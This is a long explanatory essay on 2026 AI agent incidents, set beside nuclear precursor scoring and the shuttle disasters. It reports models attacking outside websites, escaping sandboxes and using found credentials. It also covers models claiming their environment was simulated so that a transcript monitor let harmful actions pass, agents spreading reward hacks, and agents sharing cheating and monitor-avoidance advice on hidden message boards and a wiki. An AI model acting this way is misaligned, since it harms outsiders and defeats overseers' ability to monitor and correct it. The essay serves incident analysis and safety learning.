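Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two columns is zero, although Mythos 5 scores badly on both measures. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet it acted harmfully in a third of the hacking exercises. A laboratory that monitored only escape attempts would have rated it the safest of the eight. This result is suggestive at most, because it covers only eight models and the two tests differ in subject as well as in the kind of boundary. The percentages are probably higher than they would be in normal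 testing, because an AI auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

AISI's figures for a narrower kind of attack are lower. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The rate was 8 percent for Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1 percent or less for the other four.

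The newer Claude models may have done better because they are better behaved or because they recognised that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently separate the two explanations. Suspicion can also make a model's results look worse. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently if it took them to be real.

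In those 100 exercises, when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to register an account. The other five models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. An agent that gives up because it cannot register an account has, in effect, made a failed attempt. A monitor on the sandbox boundary would never record that attempt, yet the agent may succeed in the next run if the obstacle is gone.

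### The monitor that believed the agent

Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The filters on its public models would have stopped all three, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, most likely because the instructions described a hacking exercise. If these filters were used to stop evaluations automatically, they would halt every cyber test at the start.

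Another monitor, from the programming tool Claude Code, checks each action before it runs. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. The internal model's run looked much like an ordinary exercise, and the monitor was instructed to allow ordinary exercises.

In the most troubling result, a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, including the agent's chain of thought, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor therefore treated the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

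If no monitor could read an agent's reasoning, monitors would miss other incidents. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm it was causing and written it down. OpenAI's agents also wrote openly about what they were trying to do. A sensible system would let an agent's reasoning trigger an alarm but never cancel one triggered by its actions.

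### Live websites and visa forms

Some later cases involved even less of a break-in. In October 2026, The New York Times reported, in a story that Willison quotes, that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. The department processed none of them. Because the form was public, the agents didn't have to get past any security barrier, inside the sandbox or outside it.

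Anthropic had seen related behaviour in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, in which the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive on a mock website or application and reasoned that this was acceptable in a simulation. For example, it entered made-up personal details in application forms. A monitor has to identify which website the agent has reached, because keystrokes that are harmless on a mock website are a real intrusion on a government one.

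Other agents did try to break into systems, but those systems belonged to outside organizations. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents in tests involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used public data, including the records of a Portuguese web archive, to identify two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, on a US Department of Education database and on Library and Archives Canada. Although these were clearly failed attempts, a rule that covered only "a boundary of the test environment" would have missed them.

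### What else a trigger has to watch

Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared one failure, that nobody was monitoring the tests. This describes Anthropic's cases well but OpenAI's less well, since staff there received an alert in June and let the run continue. Testers also have to decide what a monitor should look for, and these cases suggest three things besides attempts to break out of the sandbox.

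One possible trigger is contact with real outsiders. If a test is supposed to be offline, a single outside connection is enough to set it off. In the Mythos 5 run, this would have given the testers plenty of time, because the agent got online at about its 30th action and published its package more than 1,300 actions later. They would have had much less time with Opus 4.7, which found the real company at about action 1,816 and was downloading users' email addresses some 25 actions after that. A person who read the alert an hour later might have been too late.

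If a test needs the internet, contact with outside systems is too common to be a useful warning sign by itself. The stages that Järviniemi and colleagues used to grade attacks suggest a better threshold. All their models frequently investigated outsiders, which affected no one. The first stage that did affect someone was creating a fake identity. A monitor could therefore ignore most reading of public pages and react when an agent opens an account, sends a message, submits code or fills in a form. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute now has live monitoring and tighter internet controls.

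The second is action outside the task's scope, which a monitor can detect only if someone has written the scope down. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents listed the permitted systems, and AISI had not told its agents to leave the public alone. Irregular's instructions did give the internal addresses of the agent's target. A monitor that compared each connection with those addresses would have caught the mix-up over the company's name, no matter how sure the agent was that the company was taking part. The agent's opinion should carry little weight. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common in Mythos 5's answers was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one too.

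The third is any sign that the environment is not what its operators think it is, such as a missing target or an agent that asks to stop. These signs are easy to detect and appear early. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, and the testers could have learned from any of those attempts that something was broken. The internal research model lost its target almost 300 actions before it broke into anyone's system. When Anthropic replayed that run with a working way to quit, the model quit every time, within four turns of finding its target gone.

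An agent's reasoning about whether its environment is real is a weaker sign. Most models produced such reasoning in a majority of AISI's simulated exercises, so a rule that halted the test each time would stop most of those models' exercises. The reasoning could still prompt someone to check whether a supposedly sealed environment can reach the internet. That check has to cover the target machines as well as the agent's own sandbox, because the internal research model reached the internet through its targets.

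## How well do failed attempts predict serious accidents?

The case for stopping a test after a failed attempt depends on the prediction that a later attempt might succeed and do harm. American nuclear engineers have tried to quantify such predictions since 1979, when a serious accident repeated an earlier, harmless event almost step by step.

### The same fault at two reactors

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as it should have. The valve then failed to close, and coolant kept escaping. The operators didn't realise this at first. Because of a misleading gauge, they thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling water. After about 20 minutes they worked out what was wrong and closed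 a second valve on the same pipe. The reactor had been running at about 9 percent of full power, and the fuel wasn't damaged.

In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could well have damaged the fuel. The company had still not sent its customers new instructions by March 28, 1979, when another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, lost its feedwater while running at nearly full power. A relief valve again stuck open, and the operators again cut back the emergency water. This time more than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve, and about half the reactor core melted. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the later crew did what its training had taught it to do.

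People single out the Davis-Besse event as a warning because a very similar accident followed it. Relief valves also stuck open at Crystal River in 1980, at Davis-Besse again in 1985 and at Turkey Point in 1986, and none of those events damaged the fuel. By then operators knew what to look for. A precursor can show how an accident would happen without being good evidence that one will, especially once people have learned from it.

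### Scoring an event that did no damage

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering volume that Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther edited. An expert panel had recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, before the accident.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020), reviewers read 300 to 400 event reports a year from power plants and set aside about 85 percent of them. Analysts study the rest, if necessary with a computer model of the plant. They treat whatever failed as failed, assign everything else its ordinary chance of failing, even if it worked on the day, and calculate the probability of damage to the reactor core. If safety equipment was out of order but nothing happened that required it, they calculate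 how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. If the other generator fails one time in 20, and the crew then fails to restore power in time one time in ten, the score is 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 200. If both generators had started, the score would have been 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 4,000. In 1996, the Catawba plant in South Carolina lost its outside power, and one generator could not deliver power for nearly two and a half hours. The NRC scored the event at 1 in 500.

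According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, an event normally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1,000,000. It becomes an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000. The NRC (1999) also used these scores to judge its own performance, with a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year. In 1982 the NRC gave a score of 39 percent to a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. The scores of precursors can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred thousand.

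The same method would give the same attempt very different scores in the two imaginary sandboxes described earlier. In the well-kept one, the attempt would score 1 in 10,000 and barely qualify as an important precursor. In the neglected one, it would score 1 in 10, higher than any event since Three Mile Island.

Since 1988 the NRC has excluded from its count ordinary emergency shutdowns in which no safety equipment fails, because the risk is usually so low. Similarly, testers could ignore a cleanly blocked attempt if they had good evidence that the remaining barriers were strong. But even the well-kept sandbox would leave a risk 100 times the NRC's basic threshold, although a laboratory might reasonably accept a higher chance of a data breach than a regulator would accept of a meltdown.

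Core damage is so rare that it is hard to say how far to trust the scores. From May 1979 to 2002, the NRC identified 21 significant precursors. Their scores add up to about 0.11, so if the scores were right, there was roughly a one in ten chance that at least one of these events would end in core damage. None did, but this is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because even if the true probabilities were five times as high, there would still have been a better than even chance of no core damage. Lesser precursors are more common, and the NRC documented 138 of them in about a decade with no significant precursors.

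As the National Academy volume points out, the program's main purpose has been to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants. It also works slowly, giving plants and regulators 60 days to review the analysis of an important precursor. Similar scoring could help a laboratory choose which failures to investigate, but it would come too late to decide whether to stop a running test.

### Why a tally is not enough

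In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. If AI tests followed the same pattern, a laboratory could forecast breakouts from the number of blocked attempts.

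The evidence is against a fixed ratio of minor to serious accidents. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who looked for Heinrich's original data but could not find it, pointed to American insurance claims between 1999 and 2003. Small claims fell by about a third, but the largest claims fell by only about 7 percent. Counting the wrong kind of small accident can also be misleading. Slips and falls have little to do with what makes a refinery explode, yet BP was reassured by improving injury rates at its American refineries before an explosion at Texas City killed 15 people in 2005.

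The share of cases that are serious can change within a single AI system. During the training run mentioned earlier, OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply while the overall rate stayed fairly level. A laboratory that tracked only the total would have missed the increase.

Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) proposed that near misses and accidents share causes, whatever their relative numbers. People often confuse this narrower claim with the triangle. The researchers tested it on British railway records, using 21 types of cause. Only three types differed significantly in frequency between near misses, accidents that caused damage, and accidents that injured or killed people. This is qualified support from one industry, and investigators may find the same causes everywhere partly because those are the causes they look for.

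OpenAI's incident fits the narrower claim quite well. The failed attempt of May 8 and the July intrusion both involved impossible tasks, persistent agents and an attack on Artifactory. A tally would have recorded the May attempt as one failure, without these details.

### What a thousand failures add up to

The number of attempts still matters, because even an unlikely success becomes likely after enough attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

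| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

AI agents can make 10,000 attempts, far more than any human burglar makes. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym experiments in July. If 20,000 agents made one attempt each, the chance of success per attempt would have to be below about 1 in 2,000,000 to keep the chance of at least one success under 1 percent.

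A single failed attempt is also very weak evidence that a barrier is strong. A barrier that gives way 95 times in 100 will still hold on the first attempt one time in 20. Even if a sandbox stops 1,000 attempts in a row, a laboratory can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about three attempts in 1,000 succeed. At three in 1,000, the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts is 95 percent, so the laboratory still couldn't rule out a breakout during those attempts.

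### When attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Even nuclear equipment can violate that assumption. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, both of the breakers that should have shut down the reactor automatically failed to open, twice in three days. The same kind of latch had jammed in both breakers, so their failures were not independent. If they had been, and each breaker failed one time in 1,000, both would fail together one time in a million.

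AI agents have even more in common, since thousands of them may run on the same model in the same kind of sandbox. On July 9 two of OpenAI's agents independently gained control of the virtual machine surrounding their sandboxes.

Similarity between agents can by itself make a breakout less likely. If 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. If the agents are identical and all try the same method against the same barrier, that chance falls to 1 in 1,000, because they all get out or all fail together.

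Agents that share what they learn are somewhat more likely to escape the first time and much more likely to escape again. Suppose a sandbox has 1,000 possible ways out and only one works. Agents that guess at random have a 63 percent chance of finding it within 1,000 tries. Agents that skip the dead ends on a shared list are certain to find it in that time, and once they add it to the list, every agent that reads the list can escape on its first try.

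OpenAI's agents behaved rather like the second group. Their successful attack on Artifactory in late May relied partly on information from the message board. In July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential files, and agents in separate evaluations then reproduced the technique. They posted a credential they had recovered, which another agent used to get further. OpenAI also found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, so a single run could contain many attempts.

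When training rewards one attempt, it can make similar attempts more likely weeks later. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to write files into the environment where the library was stored, obtained the original and copied it exactly, which earned a reward. OpenAI found in its reviews that cheating, like the probing described earlier, became more common during the training behind the July incident. It made these measurements afterwards, knowing what kind of behaviour to look for, and the curve for probing covers only part of one run. But if the trend is real, an estimate made early in training could be far too low by the end.

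### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents to study how agents influence one another. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task that could not be completed.

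When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. After three more rounds, the share of agents that cheated reached 30 percent when honest agents were silent, but stayed at 12 percent when they posted warnings.

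In the experiment most relevant to failed attempts, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the shared record then cheated too. By analogy, a barrier that blocks one agent may not discourage others that can see what it tried.

A rejected cheat is an imperfect analogy for a blocked breakout, because it still contained code that would pass the faulty test. Other agents could copy that code, whereas a blocked breakout gives them only an idea that failed. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. Results varied greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating did not always persist either. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

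The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread among Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture to make the statement trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

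It is less clear how far contagion explains the July intrusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted misbehaving agents more than it caused agents to misbehave. Most of Vaid's experiments avoid this problem, because Vaid chose which agents would see a cheat.

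### What it would take to know the odds

Nobody can yet score a failed breach attempt the way the NRC scores a failed generator. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a useful start. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR began the collection for its Frontier Risk Report of February to March 2026. It grades how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived in each case, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop it. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

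The catalogue can't be used to estimate probabilities, because METR does not give the total number of runs behind the incidents. It also contains little information about failed attempts. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the 18 incidents it considered most interesting, and it thinks there were probably other attempts that did not succeed. Another 21 incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, the company's reports on new models, but that number may reflect Anthropic's openness more than Claude's behaviour. METR cannot rule out that companies missed or did not report much more severe incidents.

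To estimate the odds, a laboratory would first need to count all its runs by model, type of task and sandbox. It would have to record every escape attempt, including blocked ones, using a definition fixed in advance, and note which barriers each attempt met and which held. It would also have to know whether the agents could communicate and whether training had rewarded similar behaviour.

Barrier failure rates are the easiest data to collect because laboratories can test barriers without waiting for an incident. Nuclear plants regularly start their emergency generators to test them, and OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. The probe results would go out of date faster than generator test results, since a new model may find a flaw that every earlier model missed.

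Links between attempts are much harder to trace from outside the company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, an investigator with transcripts of two failed attempts might be unable to tell whether the attempts were separate accidents or the result of the same training.

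## Why do organisations see warnings and carry on?

In July 1985 NASA placed a launch constraint on the space shuttle because hot gas was damaging seals in its booster rockets. The constraint barred the shuttle from flying until someone fixed the problem or justified flying with it. The manager responsible waived it before every later flight, including the one on January 28, 1986, when a seal failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

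NASA had the warning and a rule that required it to stop. OpenAI's on-call staff also had an alert when they let a run continue on June 27, 2026. Researchers have several explanations for decisions like these, and the remedy depends on which one is right. A trigger fixed in advance helps if people's standards are slipping, but it helps much less if the person who sees the warning has no power to act on it.

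### How damaged seals became normal

The boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one. The damage recurred on later flights, but the second ring held each time. According to Retro Report, a documentary producer, NASA waived its requirements for the rings instead of stopping to redesign the joint. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers also kept trying fixes, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

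The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and coined the phrase "normalization of deviance". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she concluded that managers had followed the rules, not knowingly broken them as many people had assumed, and that no one had been playing "Russian roulette". Analysis of the damage and repeated safe returns had convinced engineers and managers that the shuttle was safe to fly.

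In Vaughan's account, the same cycle kept repeating. Engineers found damage, NASA officially acknowledged the danger, reviewers examined the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the new damage with what the last review had accepted, when it should have compared it with the original design. The limit on acceptable damage therefore rose a lot in small steps, and nobody ever had to approve the whole increase at once.

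NASA also treated the damage as a measure of safety. Gas had once burned a third of the way through a ring, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because something is happening that its designers did not understand.

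NASA again saw warnings and carried on, this time with foam. On January 16, 2003, 81.7 seconds after the shuttle *Columbia*'s launch, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to NASA (2013). Hot gas entered through the damaged wing during re-entry on February 1, and another seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) concluded that foam may have come off the shuttle's tank on every mission, although the design rules required the tank to shed no debris. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10 percent of the flights for which visible evidence existed. On the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged *Columbia*, and technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. The Board reported that engineers said they would have struggled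 to clear that flight if they had known the debris was coming. During the *Challenger* inquiry, the head of the shuttle program cited a contractor's worries about foam as an example of how well NASA managed risk. The Board found a "pattern of acceptance" throughout NASA, which had tolerated the foam without enough engineering evidence.

### "Benign" behaviour in earlier AI tests

AI laboratories have been reporting smaller boundary crossings for years. OpenAI's September 2024 system card for o1, one of its first models trained to reason at length before answering, describes a hacking test in which the target machine failed to start. The model searched the network and found that testers had accidentally exposed the controls of the machine hosting the test. It used them to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. OpenAI called this "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting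 it expected from a model, but said the behaviour also had key elements of power seeking.

The word "benign" was fair in that the episode did no harm. But the episode combined a broken task, a persistent agent and poorly protected shared infrastructure, as did the attempt of May 8, 2026, 20 months later. By February 2026 such conduct had its own category. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that month, listed under overly agentic behaviour a case in which the model found someone else's misplaced access token and used it without asking.

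In September 2026, after the public learned that its agents had turned a German programming wiki into another message board, OpenAI called the episode an instance of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). That may well be accurate, but an organisation that puts each new event in a familiar category can process a long series of them without ever asking whether the series is getting worse.

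AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also had not expected to need to tell trained models to leave the public alone. Its problem was slightly different from NASA's, where the standard slipped while the hardware stayed much the same. AISI could have kept the same standard and still gone wrong, because each new model was a different hazard.

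A decision to accept a risk therefore needs an expiry date. By the time of *Columbia*'s last flight, NASA had granted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. AI testers would need to review their decisions to accept risks with each new model, which could mean several times a year.

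### Luck that looks like skill

Normalization of deviance takes years and many meetings, but some experiments suggest that people can become more comfortable with a danger within minutes, outside any organisation.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) first examines how people judge a lucky decision. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about a fictional manager of an uncrewed spacecraft who was short of time and had skipped checks on a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be at a favourable angle to the sun. In the third, the angle was unfavourable and the mission failed. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well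 above the one whose mission failed.

The researchers then put participants in charge of a simulated Mars rover with a storm on the way. According to Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary material, everybody saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. In *Harvard Business Review* in 2011, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen gave figures from a rover experiment in which a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of the participants who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms drove on, compared with only 13 percent of the others.

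Both groups knew the risk was 40 percent, but the first group was more comfortable with it. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate, and in their experiments a near miss lowered the felt risk. Giving an on-call engineer a better probability estimate might therefore change less than one would hope.

Some reassurance can be rational, however. Suppose the rover's owners think the chance of failure in each storm is equally likely to be 40 percent or 10 percent, so their average estimate is 25 percent. If the rover survives three storms, the higher figure becomes less plausible, because a rover with that risk would survive all three only 22 percent of the time (0.6³), against 73 percent for the lower one (0.9³). The owners' estimate should then fall to about 17 percent. If they already knew the risk was 40 percent, surviving three storms should not change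 their estimate.

By the same reasoning, a fully blocked attempt can reassure testers slightly, but a partial breach also proves that one barrier does not work. NASA's engineers saw the equivalent of a partial breach but treated it as a blocked attempt.

### Two ways to describe the same event

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that a near miss can make people bolder or more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared in scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

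The researchers call the first type a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. Reassurance seems to be the usual reaction. According to an overview of this research published by AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens, and safety professionals are almost alone in treating them as warnings beforehand.

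An engineer could easily record a failed breach attempt as either a success for the controls or a warning. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI's network controls blocked a connection from an agent that had already taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox. An engineer could truthfully log this as "outbound connection blocked" or as "agent controls the virtual machine; only the network controls remain". The first entry makes it easier for the reader to move on. Engineers would write the second more often if the incident form had fields for which controls failed and which remained, and adding those fields would take almost no work.

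Airlines provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed American carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after learning from their own accidents and those of competitors. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

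This fits the experiments, but a less worrying interpretation is that the unremarkable near misses may have been less dangerous, with less to learn from them. The airline data cannot fully rule that out. In the rover experiment, however, the researchers set the level of danger and kept it the same for both groups.

If the psychological explanation is right, blocked breach attempts are among the hardest warnings to learn from, because the agent gets an error message, nothing visibly breaks, and the log shows that a security control worked. The three errors at OpenAI on July 6 looked just like this.

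### The people who knew and the people who decided

Sometimes the information that would warn an organisation is spread among its people, and nobody has all of it. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied official inquiries into accidents for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters had an "incubation period", in which events that contradicted the official view of a hazard piled up because people did not notice them, misread them or could not get anyone else to listen.

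One of Turner's cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Local officials had written to the state-owned coal board about the danger three years earlier. Much of their concern was about very fine, wet waste, and when the board stopped dumping that kind, people relaxed although the heap was still unstable. Turner called the wet waste a decoy, a real but smaller problem whose solution made people feel that they had dealt with the larger one.

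OpenAI's incident fits this account better than it fits normalization of deviance. OpenAI traced the first file that an agent wrote to Artifactory to April 20, which would make the incubation period 82 days. By June 17 agents were holding two-way conversations on a second copy of Artifactory as well. The leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know what other staff had already seen of this activity. They dealt with a crashed server and a serious software flaw, and the flaw acted as a decoy, drawing their attention away from what the agents were doing.

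There is no sign that those leaders had got used to message boards. According to OpenAI's technical report, new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising them can take specialists from several teams. A security engineer may dismiss a network scan as normal for a hacking test. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, might notice that the agents are talking to each other but might have no authority over the servers.

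The German wiki may be a second example. Nolan describes a report by independent researchers, who found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits in about two months, sharing advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted directions to a backup. The activity stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

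Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully address the accusation about executives. Nolan gives no date for the visits, so it is unclear whether anyone could have warned the July 5 responders that agents were building message boards in more than one place.

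NASA had similar trouble while *Columbia* was still in orbit. Engineers tried through three channels to get pictures of the damaged wing, but managers obtained none. An alarm that stops a run automatically avoids part of the problem, because the information doesn't have to reach a manager first. But whoever investigates the stopped run may still not know what another team saw a month earlier.

### Pressure to deliver

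Vaughan also blamed what she called a culture of production, in which schedules and budgets were so much a part of the job that people no longer noticed they were trading safety against them. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA had committed to launching a major section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date.

Complaints about pressure at OpenAI began well before the 2026 incidents. Jan Leike, who led its alignment work, resigned in May 2024, saying that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). That July, The Verge reported that an unnamed OpenAI representative had conceded that the company squeezed its safety review of GPT-4o into a single week, and had called this "not the best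 way to do it". A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners".

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI model launches, resigned in 2026 and published an essay about it in *The Atlantic* that October. Robinson wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). The essay mainly criticised the policy of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear, which Robinson said "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down.

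A few people have also left Anthropic with warnings, though these can be too vague to act on. Mrinank Sharma, head of its safeguards research, wrote in February 2026 about how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

These accounts make it plausible that staff felt rushed, but none describes anyone seeing an alarm during an evaluation and letting the evaluation continue because of a launch date. The closest is the earlier report that executives answered security warnings by saying testing had to move as fast as possible, and that concerned general policy. People who resign in protest are also not representative of employees. Commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI, a government body with nothing to sell, also carried on with an outdated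 judgement.

Deadlines may have a less direct effect. Whoever stops a test causes a delay that everybody can see, while the accident that the halt prevented is invisible. A person does not have to be reckless to give the visible cost more weight, particularly on a weekend shift. (June 27 was a Saturday.)

### The warnings that nobody remembers

All of this may be unfair to the people involved. Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, and they nearly always find a warning that someone ignored. They do not look for similar warnings that people ignored without consequence.

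Suppose a laboratory logs 1,000 blocked attempts in a year, and one of them turns out to be the first step towards a serious breach. An investigator who starts from the breach will see a warning that the laboratory negligently ignored, but an engineer who responds to each attempt as it happens will see mostly noise, because the other 999 lead nowhere. Similarly, almost any of NASA's 3,233 waivers would have looked damning if the part it covered had failed.

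Knowing the outcome also distorts memory and judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people the same description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent.

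Vaughan accepts much of this. In *System Effects*, a later chapter on the two shuttle accidents, she points out that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle with anomalies on many parts on every mission. Among so many anomalies, the eroded rings and the foam did not look like the danger signals they later seemed to be.

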